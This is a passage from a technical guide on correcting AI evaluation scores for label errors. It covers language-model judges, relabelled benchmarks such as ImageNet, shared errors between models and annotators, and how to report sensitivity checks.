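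To correct the recall, write q for the share of outputs labelled harmful (6.4%), m for the share the model flags (9.25%), and j for the share that are both (4.145%). Of the flagged outputs, a fraction f would carry a harmful label even if none were harmful, so j − f·m is what the truly harmful ones add. It equals (Se − f) times the share of outputs that are harmful and flagged. In the same way, q − f equals (Se − f) times the share that are harmful. Dividing one by the other cancels Se − f:

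corrected recall = (j − f·m) / (q − f)

The label sensitivity has dropped out, so under independence the evaluator needs only the label's false-positive rate. The result depends heavily on it.

| Assumed label false-positive rate | Corrected recall |
|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 65% |
| 1% (halved) | 75% |
| 1.5% | 82% |
| 2% (true) | 90% |
| 2.4% | 98% |
| 4% (doubled) | Impossible (157%) |

The label false-positive rate cannot exceed about 2.5%, because only 225.5 of the 9,075 outputs the model did not flag carry a harmful label, and false positives cannot outnumber harmful labels. The factor-of-two check therefore gives no answer when the assumed rate is doubled. The evaluator can still report that recall ranges from 75% to 100% for false-positive rates between 1% and 2.5%.

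Estimating f well enough takes many checks. If checkers examine the labels of 1,000 harmless outputs and find 20 wrong, the 95% interval for f is 1.2% to 3.1%, so the corrected recall could be anywhere from 78% to 100%. Rechecking the 640 outputs labelled harmful takes fewer checks and works better. Removing the 190 false positives leaves 450 harmful outputs, of which the model flagged 405, so the recall is 90% without any assumed rate. This recheck doesn't find the 50 harmful outputs that were labelled harmless. If the model also missed all of them, its true recall would be 405 out of 500, or 81%.

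*Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) simulates the same problem in medical imaging, where a language model labels cases from radiologists' reports and those labels are treated as the truth when testing a diagnostic model. The simulation used 10,000 cases, varied the label sensitivity and specificity from 90% to 100%, and ran 5,000 random trials for each combination. When 10% of the cases had the disease, a perfect diagnostic model had an apparent recall of about 53%. The abstract reports this result for labels with 95% specificity, but the results section gives 90%, and the arithmetic supports 90%. A 10% false-positive rate adds 900 false cases to 1,000 real ones, and 1,000 out of 1,900 is 53%. With 95% specificity, the figure would be 69%.

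Even labels with a specificity of 99% and no missed cases would lower the apparent recall of a diagnostic model with a recall and specificity of 95% to about 88%. When 90% of the cases had the disease, missed cases in the labels instead lowered the apparent specificity of a perfect model to about 53%.

Chavoshi and colleagues also calculated how far the apparent recall could move if the label errors and the diagnostic model's errors were not independent. In their example, 30% of cases have the disease, the labels are 90% accurate in both directions, and the model has a recall and specificity of 80%. They report a range of 61.8% to 81.6%. The upper figure seems to divide by the 3,800 cases the model called positive instead of the 3,400 labeled positive. By the study's own definition it should be 91.2%, well above the true 80%. Their random trials, which assumed independence, showed mostly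 underestimates, but a model that makes the same mistakes as the labels can look better than it is.

Impossible values also occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tests whether the items that language models recommend exist in a given catalogue, using another model as the judge. On a film dataset, the judge's specificity was estimated from three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The researchers kept the uncorrected rates as their main result, which is reasonable with so few labels.

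### When the checkers also make mistakes

So far, the people who recheck labels have been infallible. Choi and colleagues drop this assumption in an appendix to their October 2026 paper on auditing. If reviewers accept right answers with probability Se and wrong ones with probability f, the share of answers they mark right differs from the true accuracy a by

f·(1 − a) − (1 − Se)·a

If a model's true accuracy is 94.4% and reviewers err 5% of the time in both directions, their errors lower its measured accuracy by 4.4 points, to the 90% in the running example.

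Correcting for this makes the score less precise, mostly because the evaluator has to estimate Se and f from answers whose correctness experts have settled. Choi and colleagues show that a bigger audit cannot remove this part of the uncertainty. In the running example, with 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones settled by experts, the corrected score has a margin of about ±4.5 points even if the ordinary reviewers mark an unlimited number of answers. Nearly all of that margin comes from the 100 right answers, because most of the model's answers are right. An evaluator with such an accurate model should therefore use most of the expert time on answers that are probably right.

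Reviewers' mistakes also distort the calibration of an automatic judge. Suppose a judge is perfect, the model it grades is right 80% of the time, and the reviewers who calibrate the judge mislabel 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. The judge then appears to accept 17% of wrong answers when it is compared with the reviewers. Correcting its 80% score with the measured error rates gives 77%, the score the reviewers themselves would have given. Choi and colleagues give a formula that recovers the judge's real error rates, but it requires known reviewer error rates and independence between judge and reviewer. They derive these results but don't test them on noisy labels, and their experiments treat the benchmarks' answer keys as correct.

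### Scores given by language-model judges

Many evaluators now let one language model grade another's answers and use a small set of human labels to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity. They can then correct the judge's score with the Rogan-Gladen formula. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval for the corrected score that accounts for the uncertainty in both rates, and in their simulations it contained the true value about 95% of the time. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models answers better, the correction reduced the bias in the win rates of all six models tested, although the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

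Having people grade answers directly would often give a more precise result than using the same number of human labels to correct an AI score. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena gave a more precise result than direct human grading. Choi and colleagues found that using an AI judge reduced the number of human labels needed for only 6 of 56 pairs of model and judge on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and for none on a benchmark with images.

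The main attraction of the correction is that an evaluator can estimate a judge's error rates once and reuse them. Lee and colleagues show that it stays unbiased when the new model is right more or less often than the old one, while several alternatives do not. But this requires the judge to have the same error rates on both models' answers. If it does not, the corrected score is off by

[a·(Se − Se′) + (1 − a)·(f − f′)] / (Se′ − f′)

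where Se and f are the judge's real rates on the new model's answers and Se′ and f′ are the assumed ones. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives an equivalent formula and tests how much the mismatch matters. Two judges graded the reasoning of a small model, Gemma 3 12B, on MMLU-Pro questions without seeing its final answer. Fiedler corrected the scores with error rates measured on another small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and then with rates measured on Gemma 3 itself.

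| Subject and judge | True accuracy | Judge's raw score | Corrected, borrowed rates | Corrected, own rates | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, Mistral Large | 73.8% | 77.6% | 66.8% | 72.0% | 74.2% |
| Math, Gemma 4 31B | 73.8% | 71.0% | 69.0% | 73.9% | 74.1% |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 76.6% | 69.9% | 24.4% | 57.5% | 80.7% |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 76.6% | 66.7% | 41.7% | 57.0% | 80.5% |
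| Law, Mistral Large | 33.4% | 72.3% | 35.1% | 1.9% | 36.7% |

In four of the five rows, the score corrected with borrowed rates is further from the truth than the raw score. The first row is close to a natural test of a factor-of-two error in an assumed rate. Mistral Large rejected 11% of Gemma 3's correct math answers and 5% of Qwen's, so the borrowed false-negative rate was about half the real one. The correction increased the error from about 4 points to 7, and Fiedler attributes about 5 of the 7 to the borrowed rates. In biology, the judge rejected 25% of Gemma 3's correct answers and 1% of Qwen's, and the corrected score was 52 points too low.

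The correction can fail even when the error rates are measured on the right model. In biology, Mistral Large was barely better than chance at judging Gemma 3's answers. Its sensitivity and false-positive rate differed by only 0.09, and the interval around 57.5% ran from 0 to 100%. PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference that starts from human labels on the model's own answers, was much steadier. It gives the judge little weight when the judge is poor. Fiedler also cites *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) for the finding that PPI++ is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen estimate even when the judge's error rates are stable.

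A judge's error rates change between models because models write different kinds of answers, and probably not because the judge sees a different model's name, which is often hidden. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of AI agents that carry out tasks on the web. Three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes when the record of the agent's actions was short, but only 18% to 48% when it was long. The same judge would therefore give a lower score to an agent that took more steps to do the same work. In an example in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), a judge's sensitivity is three points lower for an improved system, which makes a real gain of 2 points appear as a loss of 0.25.

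Ameur and colleagues then simulated four agents and gave the correction the judge's exact average error rates, measured on a different mix of records. The corrected success rate was off by as much as 24.5 points, and the 95% intervals contained the true rate 1.6% of the time. More calibration data of the same kind would not have helped, because the averages were already exact. Estimating separate error rates for 48 types of record helped, but required many labels. With 600 human labels, only 21% of the new agent's records belonged to a type with enough labels to estimate both rates, compared with 80% with 4,800 labels. Having people grade a random sample of each agent's own records kept the largest bias below 0.3 points. Ameur and colleagues recommend this as the default whenever an evaluator can afford human labels.

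Assuming a slightly wrong error rate can still give a better estimate than assuming none. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) analyses an evaluator who fixes the judge's error rates in advance and combines many outputs scored by the judge with a few graded by people. The bias from wrong rates does not shrink as the data grow, but fixing the rates reduces the sampling error, which matters most when human labels are scarce. As with a rare exposure, the false-positive rate matters most. At a 5% failure rate, an error in it causes 19 times the bias of an equal error in the judge's sensitivity.

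Their formulas allow a factor-of-two check. Suppose a judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of good outputs, and people have graded 100 of 2,000 outputs.

| Judge's assumed false-positive rate | Typical error in the 5% failure rate |
|---|---|
| None, estimated from the 100 graded outputs | 1.4 points |
| 1% (halved) | 1.2 points |
| 2% (true) | 0.6 points |
| 4% (doubled) | 2.1 points |

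Halving the rate does slightly less harm than assuming nothing, and doubling it does more harm than either. The advantage of halving disappears once people have graded about 160 of the 3,200 outputs. The formulas assume large samples, and 100 graded outputs would contain only about five failures, so the first row is probably optimistic.

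## Comparing two AI systems scored on the same labels

Evaluators often care more about which of two models is better than about how good either one is. Because the same label errors affect both models' scores, much of the distortion cancels out in the difference between the scores.

### With independent errors, the lead only shrinks

On a task with two possible answers, a model with true accuracy a and independent errors agrees with the labels on a share e + (1 − 2e)·a of the items. The first e is the same for both models, so it drops out of the difference:

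observed gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap

Suppose model A agrees with the labels on 90% of 2,000 items and model B on 87%. The factor-of-two check gives these results.

| Assumed label error rate | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 90.0% | 87.0% | 3.0 points |
| 2.5% (halved) | 92.1% | 88.9% | 3.2 points |
| 5% | 94.4% | 91.1% | 3.3 points |
| 10% (doubled) | 100% | 96.3% | 3.8 points |

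Model A's score changes by almost eight points between the halved and the doubled rate, but its lead changes by 0.6 points. The lead cannot change sign while e is below one half, so an evaluator with only a rough idea of e can still rank the models.

As in the solvent study, the correction also increases the sampling error. If the models give different answers on 200 items, and the label matches A's answer on 130 of them and B's on 70, A's raw lead is 3 points with a 95% margin of about ±1.4. Dividing both numbers by 0.9 gives 3.3 ± 1.5.

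Even with independent errors, the ranking of two systems can change if the labels are wrong more often for one class than for the other. Suppose half the items are positive, and the labels miss 20% of the positives but never mislabel a negative. Model A's recall is five points higher than Model B's and its specificity is four points lower, so A is actually half a point more accurate. Scored against these labels, A appears half a point less accurate, because a difference in recall counts for only 1 − 2 × 0.20, or 60%, of its real size.

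Something similar may have happened to POPE, a benchmark that asks models whether an object appears in an image. *RePOPE* (2025) reports that relabelling the benchmark revealed errors unevenly split between the "yes" and "no" items. With the new labels, the models generally had higher recall and lower precision, but their rankings on each measure stayed roughly the same. Their rankings on F1, which combines the two measures, changed so much that some of the best models dropped to the bottom.

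### The tipping point for shared errors

Without independence, each model's true accuracy is its observed accuracy plus e minus twice its shared errors, x. Subtracting one model's equation from the other's removes e altogether:

true gap = observed gap − 2 × (shared errors of A − shared errors of B)

Model A's 3-point lead over model B disappears if A agrees with wrong labels on 30 more of the 2,000 items (1.5%) than B does. Correcting each of those 30 labels closes the gap by two items, because A loses a correct answer and B gains one.

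Whether 1.5 points is a lot depends on how many wrong labels there are.

| Label error rate | Extra share of the wrong labels that A must repeat to lose its lead |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 60% |
| 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 15% |

If the label error rate e is below 1.5%, there are too few wrong labels to reverse the lead. In general, on a task with two answers, wrong labels can't reverse a lead of more than 2e.

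Items on which the two models give the same answer don't affect the gap in accuracy, whether or not the label is correct. An evaluator can therefore compare A and B by relabelling only the 200 items on which they differ, without estimating e or x. This catches every label error that affects the result, whereas rechecking only one model's disagreements with the labels can miss some. It also works with more than two possible answers.

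A model can make the same errors as the labels without having copied them. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) derives a formula for labels whose error rate varies from item to item. The gap between two models' scores shrinks by the factor that the single-score correction divides by, and each model's score also depends on the covariance between the label's chance of being wrong on an item and the model's chance of being right. A model that fails mostly on hard items, where annotators fail too, therefore scores better than an equally accurate model that fails on easy ones.

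### Learning from the same annotators

A model trained on labels from the same people who labelled the test can learn their habits, including their mistakes. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled the test images of 625 ImageNet classes and scored 13 models on both the old and the new labels. They also report how often each model was right under both sets. Subtracting that share from a model's old score gives the share of images on which it matched an old label that the new labels count as wrong. The old label was wrong on 9.5% of the images, excluding those that show no ImageNet object.

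| Model | Score on old labels | Score on new labels | Shared errors, share of all images | Share of the wrong labels repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 90.1% | 90.0% | 5.8% | 61% |
| EfficientNetV2-XL | 85.3% | 86.5% | 5.2% | 55% |
| DINOv3, using labelled examples | 84.2% | 85.6% | 5.1% | 54% |
| SigLIP 2 (giant) | 84.1% | 87.1% | 4.5% | 48% |
| DINOv3, using class names | 81.0% | 85.0% | 4.2% | 44% |
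| GPT-4o | 76.4% | 82.4% | 3.6% | 38% |

The first three models used ImageNet labels, either in training or, for DINOv3, by looking up the most similar labelled images. The other three worked from the class names. The two DINOv3 rows are close to a controlled comparison, but the version that used labelled examples was also a much larger network.

EfficientNetV2-XL scored 1.1 points higher than SigLIP 2 on the old labels but 0.6 points lower on the new ones. Its answers matched wrong old labels on a share of images 0.7 percentage points larger than SigLIP 2's, and it gained one point less from answers that only the new labels accept. Some of those answers name a second object in the picture, so label errors don't explain the whole change.

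The largest difference in the last column is 23 points, between EVA-02 and GPT-4o. In the example of models A and B, a difference of that size would leave A ahead at a label error rate of 5% but not at 10%.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) found a larger effect when it compared 34 ImageNet classifiers on only the mislabelled images for which reviewers had agreed on a new label. The large network NASNet ranked first on the original, wrong labels and 29th on the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 moved from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn the annotators' systematic errors, or that years of choosing designs by their test scores may have favoured models that reproduce those errors.

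The method itself causes part of this reversal. A model that repeats a wrong label is marked wrong against the corrected one, so the more often a model agrees with the wrong labels, the lower its maximum possible score on the corrected labels. The researchers also found these images by looking for labels that a ResNet-50 rejected, and the corrected label was the one it preferred. That favours ResNet-50, which rose from 20th to 2nd, and probably the closely related ResNet-18.

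A classifier does not always measurably reproduce errors in the labels it is tested against, even when its training labels come from the same source. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 students judge 50 knee X-rays with and without help from a classifier trained on labels from the same public collection. An independent panel of radiologists disputed 28 of the original labels. The classifier agreed with 17 of those (61%) and with 18 of the other 22 (82%), so its agreement was not higher on the disputed labels. However, the set was small, and the researchers had fixed the classifier's number of errors when they chose the images.

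The classifier's help raised the students' accuracy by 4.9 points on the original labels but by only 2.4 points on the panel's labels, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant in the main analysis. Most of the difference between the two gains came from 23 images that the panel found impossible to classify and left out. The panel's labels are not clearly better than the original ones, because its members agreed only slightly on the full grading scale.

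### Seen test items and labels drafted by a model

A model trained on the test questions and their answer key can reproduce a wrong answer that it would not otherwise have given. This is hard to measure because developers rarely publish their training data. Kisel and colleagues avoided the problem for their new labels by testing the models before releasing the labels.

Many test sets now get their labels from a language model, which gives models similar to the labeller an advantage. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The overlap is substantial, and higher among more accurate models. A strong model is therefore likely to repeat the mistakes of a strong labeller, even if different companies built them.

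Agreement between two models is not a reliable check for errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that on three datasets, 8% to 37% of what two models both accepted was false, though on a fourth the figure was below 3%. On the first three, contradictions in the models' answers proved without human labels that at least 2% to 11% was false, depending on the dataset.

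*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) describes a test set whose labels came from the same generator as the training labels. A language model from another family agreed with the labels on 96.5% of the 1,065 test items. The 37 disputed items accounted for 11% of the trained model's mistakes. The 3.5% disagreement rate misses any items that both labellers got wrong in the same way.

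Shared preferences can have the same effect as shared training data. Land and Bikel found items in RM-Bench, a test for models that grade other models' answers, where the answer labeled better had been forced to be short and the answer labeled worse was detailed but contained a planted flaw. The detailed answer was sometimes still more useful, and on those items a grader that simply favors short answers gets undeserved credit.

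### Annotators who see a model's answer

Having people review a model's draft labels does not remove the problem. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had five crowdworkers assign themes to each of 200 quotes from community conversations about health (*Just Put a Human in the Loop?*). Some workers saw suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama, and a control group saw none. The researchers then scored each model against the majority labels.

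| Model | F1 on labels from people working alone | F1 on labels from people who saw that model's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama | 0.44 | 0.79 |

GPT-4 and Llama scored nearly the same on the unassisted labels. An evaluator who compared them on labels made with GPT-4's help would probably have seen a clear lead for GPT-4. Llama's score would also have risen somewhat, because its labels matched GPT-4's with an F1 of 0.62. The experiment shows that the assisted labels moved towards GPT-4's, but because the task is subjective, it cannot show that they were wrong.

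Experts also seem to be swayed by model suggestions. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), experts' agreement with a model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% once they saw its suggestions. Other studies found more resistance. Students in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) corrected many suggested labels and seemed less prone to accept the model's errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), where annotators checked tables of emissions data, those who liked AI less were more accurate because they corrected more of its errors. Suggestions may well sway annotators less when an item has a checkable answer.

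The relabelling of ImageNet has this weakness too. In the earlier *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), raters judged labels proposed by a set of models. The annotators for Kisel and colleagues saw a model's top 20 predictions for each image. The new labels may therefore favour models similar to those that made the suggestions, and some of the gains in the ImageNet table could come from new shared errors replacing old ones.

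### Rankings before and after relabelling

In most studies, correcting the labels changed the systems' scores a lot but their ranking only a little. Northcutt and colleagues found that the overall ranking of their 34 classifiers stayed largely the same. They then removed correctly labelled images at random to imitate a noisier test. ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 on the corrected labels once 9% of the remaining images were ones that had originally been mislabelled, about three times the share before the removal.

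*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) extended the relabelling to all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and reports scores for ten models. Four of the 45 possible pairs changed order. In each of the four, EfficientNetV2 or DINOv3 had led a SigLIP model by between 0.3 and 1.6 points and then fell behind it.

Larger gaps changed in size but kept their sign. EVA-02's lead over GPT-5.4 shrank from 18.8 to 13.7 points. A correction that assumes independent errors would have increased the lead to more than 20 points, which is the wrong direction.

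Guo rescored 103 models on the half of ImageNet-Hard that comes from ImageNet. Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings was 0.93, which means that about 3.5% of model pairs changed order. Models in the top ten moved by up to two places. The best model's accuracy rose by only one point, even though many of its answers were marked differently. It was now right on 26% of the items it had originally got wrong, and wrong on 13% of those it had got right, because their old labels named objects that were not in the picture.

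Other tests show similar shifts. When *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) rescored nine models on labels corrected by experts, the scores rose and the ranking changed. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) removed the tasks that an AI auditor judged faulty from two tests of AI agents. Average performance rose by nearly 10% on each, and the rankings shifted. The auditor was not always right, so the cleaned tests probably lost some sound tasks.

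The cancellation only works if both models are scored on the same labels. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 49% on the original version of an office-work benchmark and 57% on the corrected one, even though the corrections changed the wording or answer key of only 8% of the tasks and the grading of a few more. Comparing a new model's score on the corrected version with GPT-4's old score would add eight points to the new model's lead.

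### One system, two groups of people

Evaluators also compare how well one system works for different groups, such as speakers of two dialects. The labels for the two groups can have different error rates, and then e no longer cancels:

true gap = observed gap + (e of group 1 − e of group 2) − 2 × (shared errors in group 1 − shared errors in group 2)

Suppose a system scores 90% for both groups, but the label error rate e is 5% in one group and 2.5% in the other. If the errors are independent, the true accuracies are 94.4% and 92.1%, a gap of 2.3 points that doesn't appear in the scores. A factor of two in e therefore matters much more when comparing groups than when comparing two models.

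*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) is an early analysis of this problem for tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Researchers test these tools against rearrests, but police may be more likely to arrest people from one group for the same offence. Fogliato and colleagues therefore ask how many unrecorded reoffenders it would take to overturn a finding about fairness. For simplicity, they assume that there are no false arrests and that only white defendants have unrecorded offences.

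Their bounds come from moving people between the cells of a table of flags and rearrests. Take 1,000 white defendants, of whom 400 were rearrested, and a tool that flagged 23% of those who were not rearrested and missed 48% of those who were. These are the observed error rates of COMPAS, a widely debated commercial tool, for white defendants. The tool flagged 138 of the 600 people who were not rearrested. Suppose 50 of those 600 did reoffend. If the tool flagged all 50, its true false-positive rate is 88 out of 550, or 16%, and it missed 43% of reoffenders. If it flagged none of them, its true false-positive rate is 138 out of 550, or 25%, and it missed 54% of reoffenders.

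Fogliato and colleagues examined how much unrecorded reoffending could change the conclusions drawn from two datasets. COMPAS appeared to be calibrated, meaning that a given score implied the same chance of rearrest for black and white defendants. If 4% of the white defendants had reoffended without being rearrested, the tool might not be calibrated for actual offences, depending on those defendants' scores. At 7%, it could be miscalibrated whatever their scores. A tool built on sentencing data from Pennsylvania seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders, but unrecorded reoffending by 3% of them could explain the whole discrepancy.

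These worst-case ranges can be too wide to be useful. The chance that COMPAS ranks a random white reoffender above a random white non-reoffender is 0.69 when measured by rearrests. With 12% unrecorded reoffenders, enough to make the two groups' reoffending rates equal, that chance could be anywhere from 0.51, hardly better than a coin toss, to 0.84. Assuming that every reoffender in a group is equally likely to go unrecorded narrows the range, but this again assumes independent errors, now within each group.

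*The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) replaces the earlier algebra for a single problem with a general method based on causal models. The method covers both biased labels and selection, where the data include only some of the people the system will judge. *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (2023) criticizes such analyses for depending on an assumed amount of label error and a small set of benchmarks. It instead adds a known amount of error to the labels and measures how well correction methods restore fairness.

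## How to report the check

An evaluator who corrects a score for label error chooses some of the numbers used in the correction. To judge the corrected score, readers need to see those numbers, their sources, and how much the score changes when the numbers change. For epidemiology, Lash and colleagues recommend presenting a bias analysis in this order: the objective, the formula, the assumed values with the reasons for them, one worked calculation, and all the results. The same order works for an AI evaluation.

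### The steps

1. State what the score estimates and which decision depends on it. For a spam filter, this could be the share of messages it sorts correctly or its recall on spam. The choice determines which error rates matter, since the corrected recall depends only on the label's false-positive rate if errors are independent.
2. Give the observed score, with its counts and sampling interval, before any correction.
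3. List each assumed error rate with its source: how many labels someone rechecked, how they chose them, and who did the checking. If a rate comes from another dataset, explain why it should apply. An expert's guess is a weak source, because experts tend to be overconfident, and Lash and colleagues advise analysts to read the published evidence themselves.
4. Decide on the changes to the rates before seeing any corrected score. Analysts who already know which value would overturn a result may judge that value more or less plausible because of it. In *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases*, the researchers froze their design before the main analyses, and they labelled the 20 comparison outcomes they added after peer review as later additions. An evaluator who thinks of another run later can do the same.
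5. Correct the score with each rate halved and doubled on its own, then with the rates changed together. In their Alzheimer's study, Wang and colleagues varied the label sensitivity at one fixed specificity and the specificity at one fixed sensitivity, so their results do not show what happens when both are off.
6. Report impossible combinations instead of dropping them, and give the limit beyond which a rate becomes impossible. In a simulation, report the share of discarded draws.
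7. Vary the shared errors. Epidemiologists know the same problem from surveys: people who overrate their neighbourhood may also overrate their own fitness, which can create a strong association where none exists.
8. Give the tipping point as a quantity that readers can judge. If several conclusions are at stake, give one for each. The stress study calculated how much undocumented stress it would take to hide a true hazard ratio of 1.20, 1.30 or 1.50.

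Lash and colleagues also encourage analysts to publish their code. Showing the intermediate numbers also helps readers find mistakes. Readers can find the formula mistake in the 2025 breastfeeding preprint only because its table lists the sensitivities and specificities next to the odds ratios calculated from them.

### A filled-in example

The running example is a spam filter that agrees with the labels on 1,800 of 2,000 messages. Suppose that half the messages are labeled spam and that the 200 disagreements split evenly between the two labels. The filter will be used only if it is right at least 92% of the time.

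The evaluator has 400 older messages labeled by the same annotators, and experts have determined that 200 are spam and 200 are legitimate. The annotators mislabeled ten in each group, so both assumed error rates are 5%, each with a 95% interval from 2.4% to 9.0%. Nobody has measured how many of the wrong labels the filter repeats. The evaluator first assumes that the filter's errors are independent of the annotators' errors, then tries assuming that the filter repeats 25%, 50% and 100% of the wrong labels. Typical ImageNet classifiers repeat close to 50%.

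With these balanced counts, the correction for independent errors is short. The filter agrees with the labels 40 points more often than the 50% that chance would give, and label errors have shrunk this excess by a factor of one minus the two error rates:

corrected score = 50% + 40% / (1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate)

With both rates at 5%, this is 50% + 40%/0.90, or 94.4%.

| Assumption | Label false-negative rate | Label false-positive rate | Corrected score | 95% sampling interval |
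|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 0 | 90.0% | 88.7–91.3% |
| Assumed rates, independent errors | 5% | 5% | 94.4% | 93.0–95.9% |
| False-negative rate halved | 2.5% | 5% | 93.2% | 91.8–94.7% |
| False-positive rate halved | 5% | 2.5% | 93.2% | 91.8–94.7% |
| False-negative rate doubled | 10% | 5% | 97.1% (limit) | 95.5–98.6% |
| False-positive rate doubled | 5% | 10% | 97.1% (limit) | 95.5–98.6% |
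| One halved, the other doubled | 2.5% or 10% | 10% or 2.5% | 95.7% (limit) | 94.2–97.2% |
| Both halved | 2.5% | 2.5% | 92.1% | 90.7–93.5% |
| Both doubled | 10% | 10% | 100% (limit) | 98.4–100% |
| Filter repeats 25% of wrong labels | 5% | 5% | 92.5% | 91.2–93.8% |
| Filter repeats 50% of wrong labels | 5% | 5% | 90.0% | 88.7–91.3% |
| Filter repeats all wrong labels | 5% | 5% | 85.0% | 83.7–86.3% |
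| Both doubled, filter repeats 25% | 10% | 10% | 95.0% | 93.7–96.3% |
| Both doubled, filter repeats all | 10% | 10% | 80.0% | 78.7–81.3% |

"Limit" marks the rows where the rate is the highest the data allow. Of the 1,000 messages that the filter lets through, 100 have a spam label, so under independence the label's false-positive rate cannot exceed 10%. The same reasoning limits the false-negative rate to 10%. The sampling intervals treat the assumed rates as exact.

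With independent errors, the filter passes the 92% requirement if both rates are at least 2.4%. At the assumed 5%, it fails once it repeats more than 30% of the wrong labels. The evaluator can put the result in three sentences:

> The filter agrees with the labels on 90.0% of 2,000 messages (95% sampling interval 88.7% to 91.3%). If 5% of the labels in each class are wrong and the filter's errors are independent of the label errors, the filter is right on about 94.4% of messages. That estimate falls to 92.1% if the label error rates are halved and rises to 100% if they are doubled. With 5% of labels wrong, the filter's accuracy is below the required 92% if it repeats more than 30% of the wrong labels, and nobody has measured that share.

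A share above 30% is quite possible, since the six models in the table of relabelled ImageNet results repeated between 38% and 61% of the wrong labels. The evaluator therefore cannot say that the filter passes, although the corrected score of 94.4% and its sampling interval are both above 92%.

### What each kind of summary leaves out

An evaluator with space for only one figure has several ways to condense such a table.

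| Summary | Result for the spam filter | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 80% to 100% across all runs | How likely each run is |
| Tipping point | Below 92% if the filter repeats over 30% of wrong labels | Whether 30% is plausible |
| Bounds | 85% to 95% if 5% of labels are wrong | Where in the range the truth probably lies |
| Simulation interval | 92.1% to 98.7%, median 94.4% | Whether the assumed distribution has the right centre |
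| Prediction-powered inference | 94.3% ± 1.8 points, after 400 rechecks | Mistakes made by the people who recheck |

The range from a grid depends on the factor the evaluator chooses. Here, a factor of two gives 92.1% to 100%, and a factor of 1.5 would give 92.9% to 97.1% from the same data. The range is not a 95% confidence interval, which comes from a procedure that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated samples if its assumptions hold.

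Tipping points avoid assumed values, but Lash and colleagues have several objections to them. A tipping point shows whether bias could explain a result away, and it doesn't estimate the true value. When several biases are possible, many combinations of them could explain the result away, some plausible and some not. For the spam filter, the tipping point is 10% repetition if both label error rates are 2.5%, and 40% if both are 10%.

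The simulation interval in the table assumes that the two error rates are equal and independent of the filter's errors. Their distribution is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, with a median of 5% and 95% of its weight between 2.5% and 10%. About one draw in forty is above 10% and therefore impossible. Discarding those draws lowers the top of the interval from 100% to 98.7%.

A simulation does not protect against a wrong assumption, however many draws it uses. Suppose the evaluator believed the error rates were about 2.5% and put 95% of the weight between 1.5% and 4%. The interval would run from 91.2% to 93.5%. If the real rates were 5% and the errors were independent, the interval would miss the true value of 94.4%.

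The shape of the distribution can also matter. Lash and colleagues call a flat distribution exceptionally unrealistic. If it starts at a sensitivity of 0.6, it makes 0.599 impossible and 0.601 as likely as 0.8. In the one published comparison they knew of, shape made little difference when the centre and spread were the same. Shape can matter more near an impossible value, as in the Tehran study of alcohol and breast cancer.

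Gerlach-Wood and colleagues add that a simulation interval cannot necessarily be interpreted directly as a probability. A Bayesian interval can, but the probability is conditional on the model and the assumed distributions.

A correction method's average bias over many datasets can look small even when most of its intervals miss the truth. For example, if a method puts five benchmark scores 3 points too high and five others 3 points too low, with margins of ±1.5 points, its average error is zero but none of its ten intervals contains the true score. The risk difference had the same problem in the breastfeeding simulations with doubled parameters, where its average bias looked small but most intervals missed the truth. An evaluator who recommends a method should report coverage along with average bias.

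### Prediction-powered inference

An evaluator who can recheck some of the test items themselves does not need an assumed label error rate. Suppose experts recheck a random 400 of the 2,000 messages and find that the filter is right on 376 (94.0%). On those 400 messages, the filter agreed with the old labels 358 times (89.5%), slightly less than its 90.0% on the whole set, so the sample was probably a little harder than average. Prediction-powered inference uses this difference to adjust the score:

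estimate = score on checked items + w × (agreement on all items − agreement on checked items)

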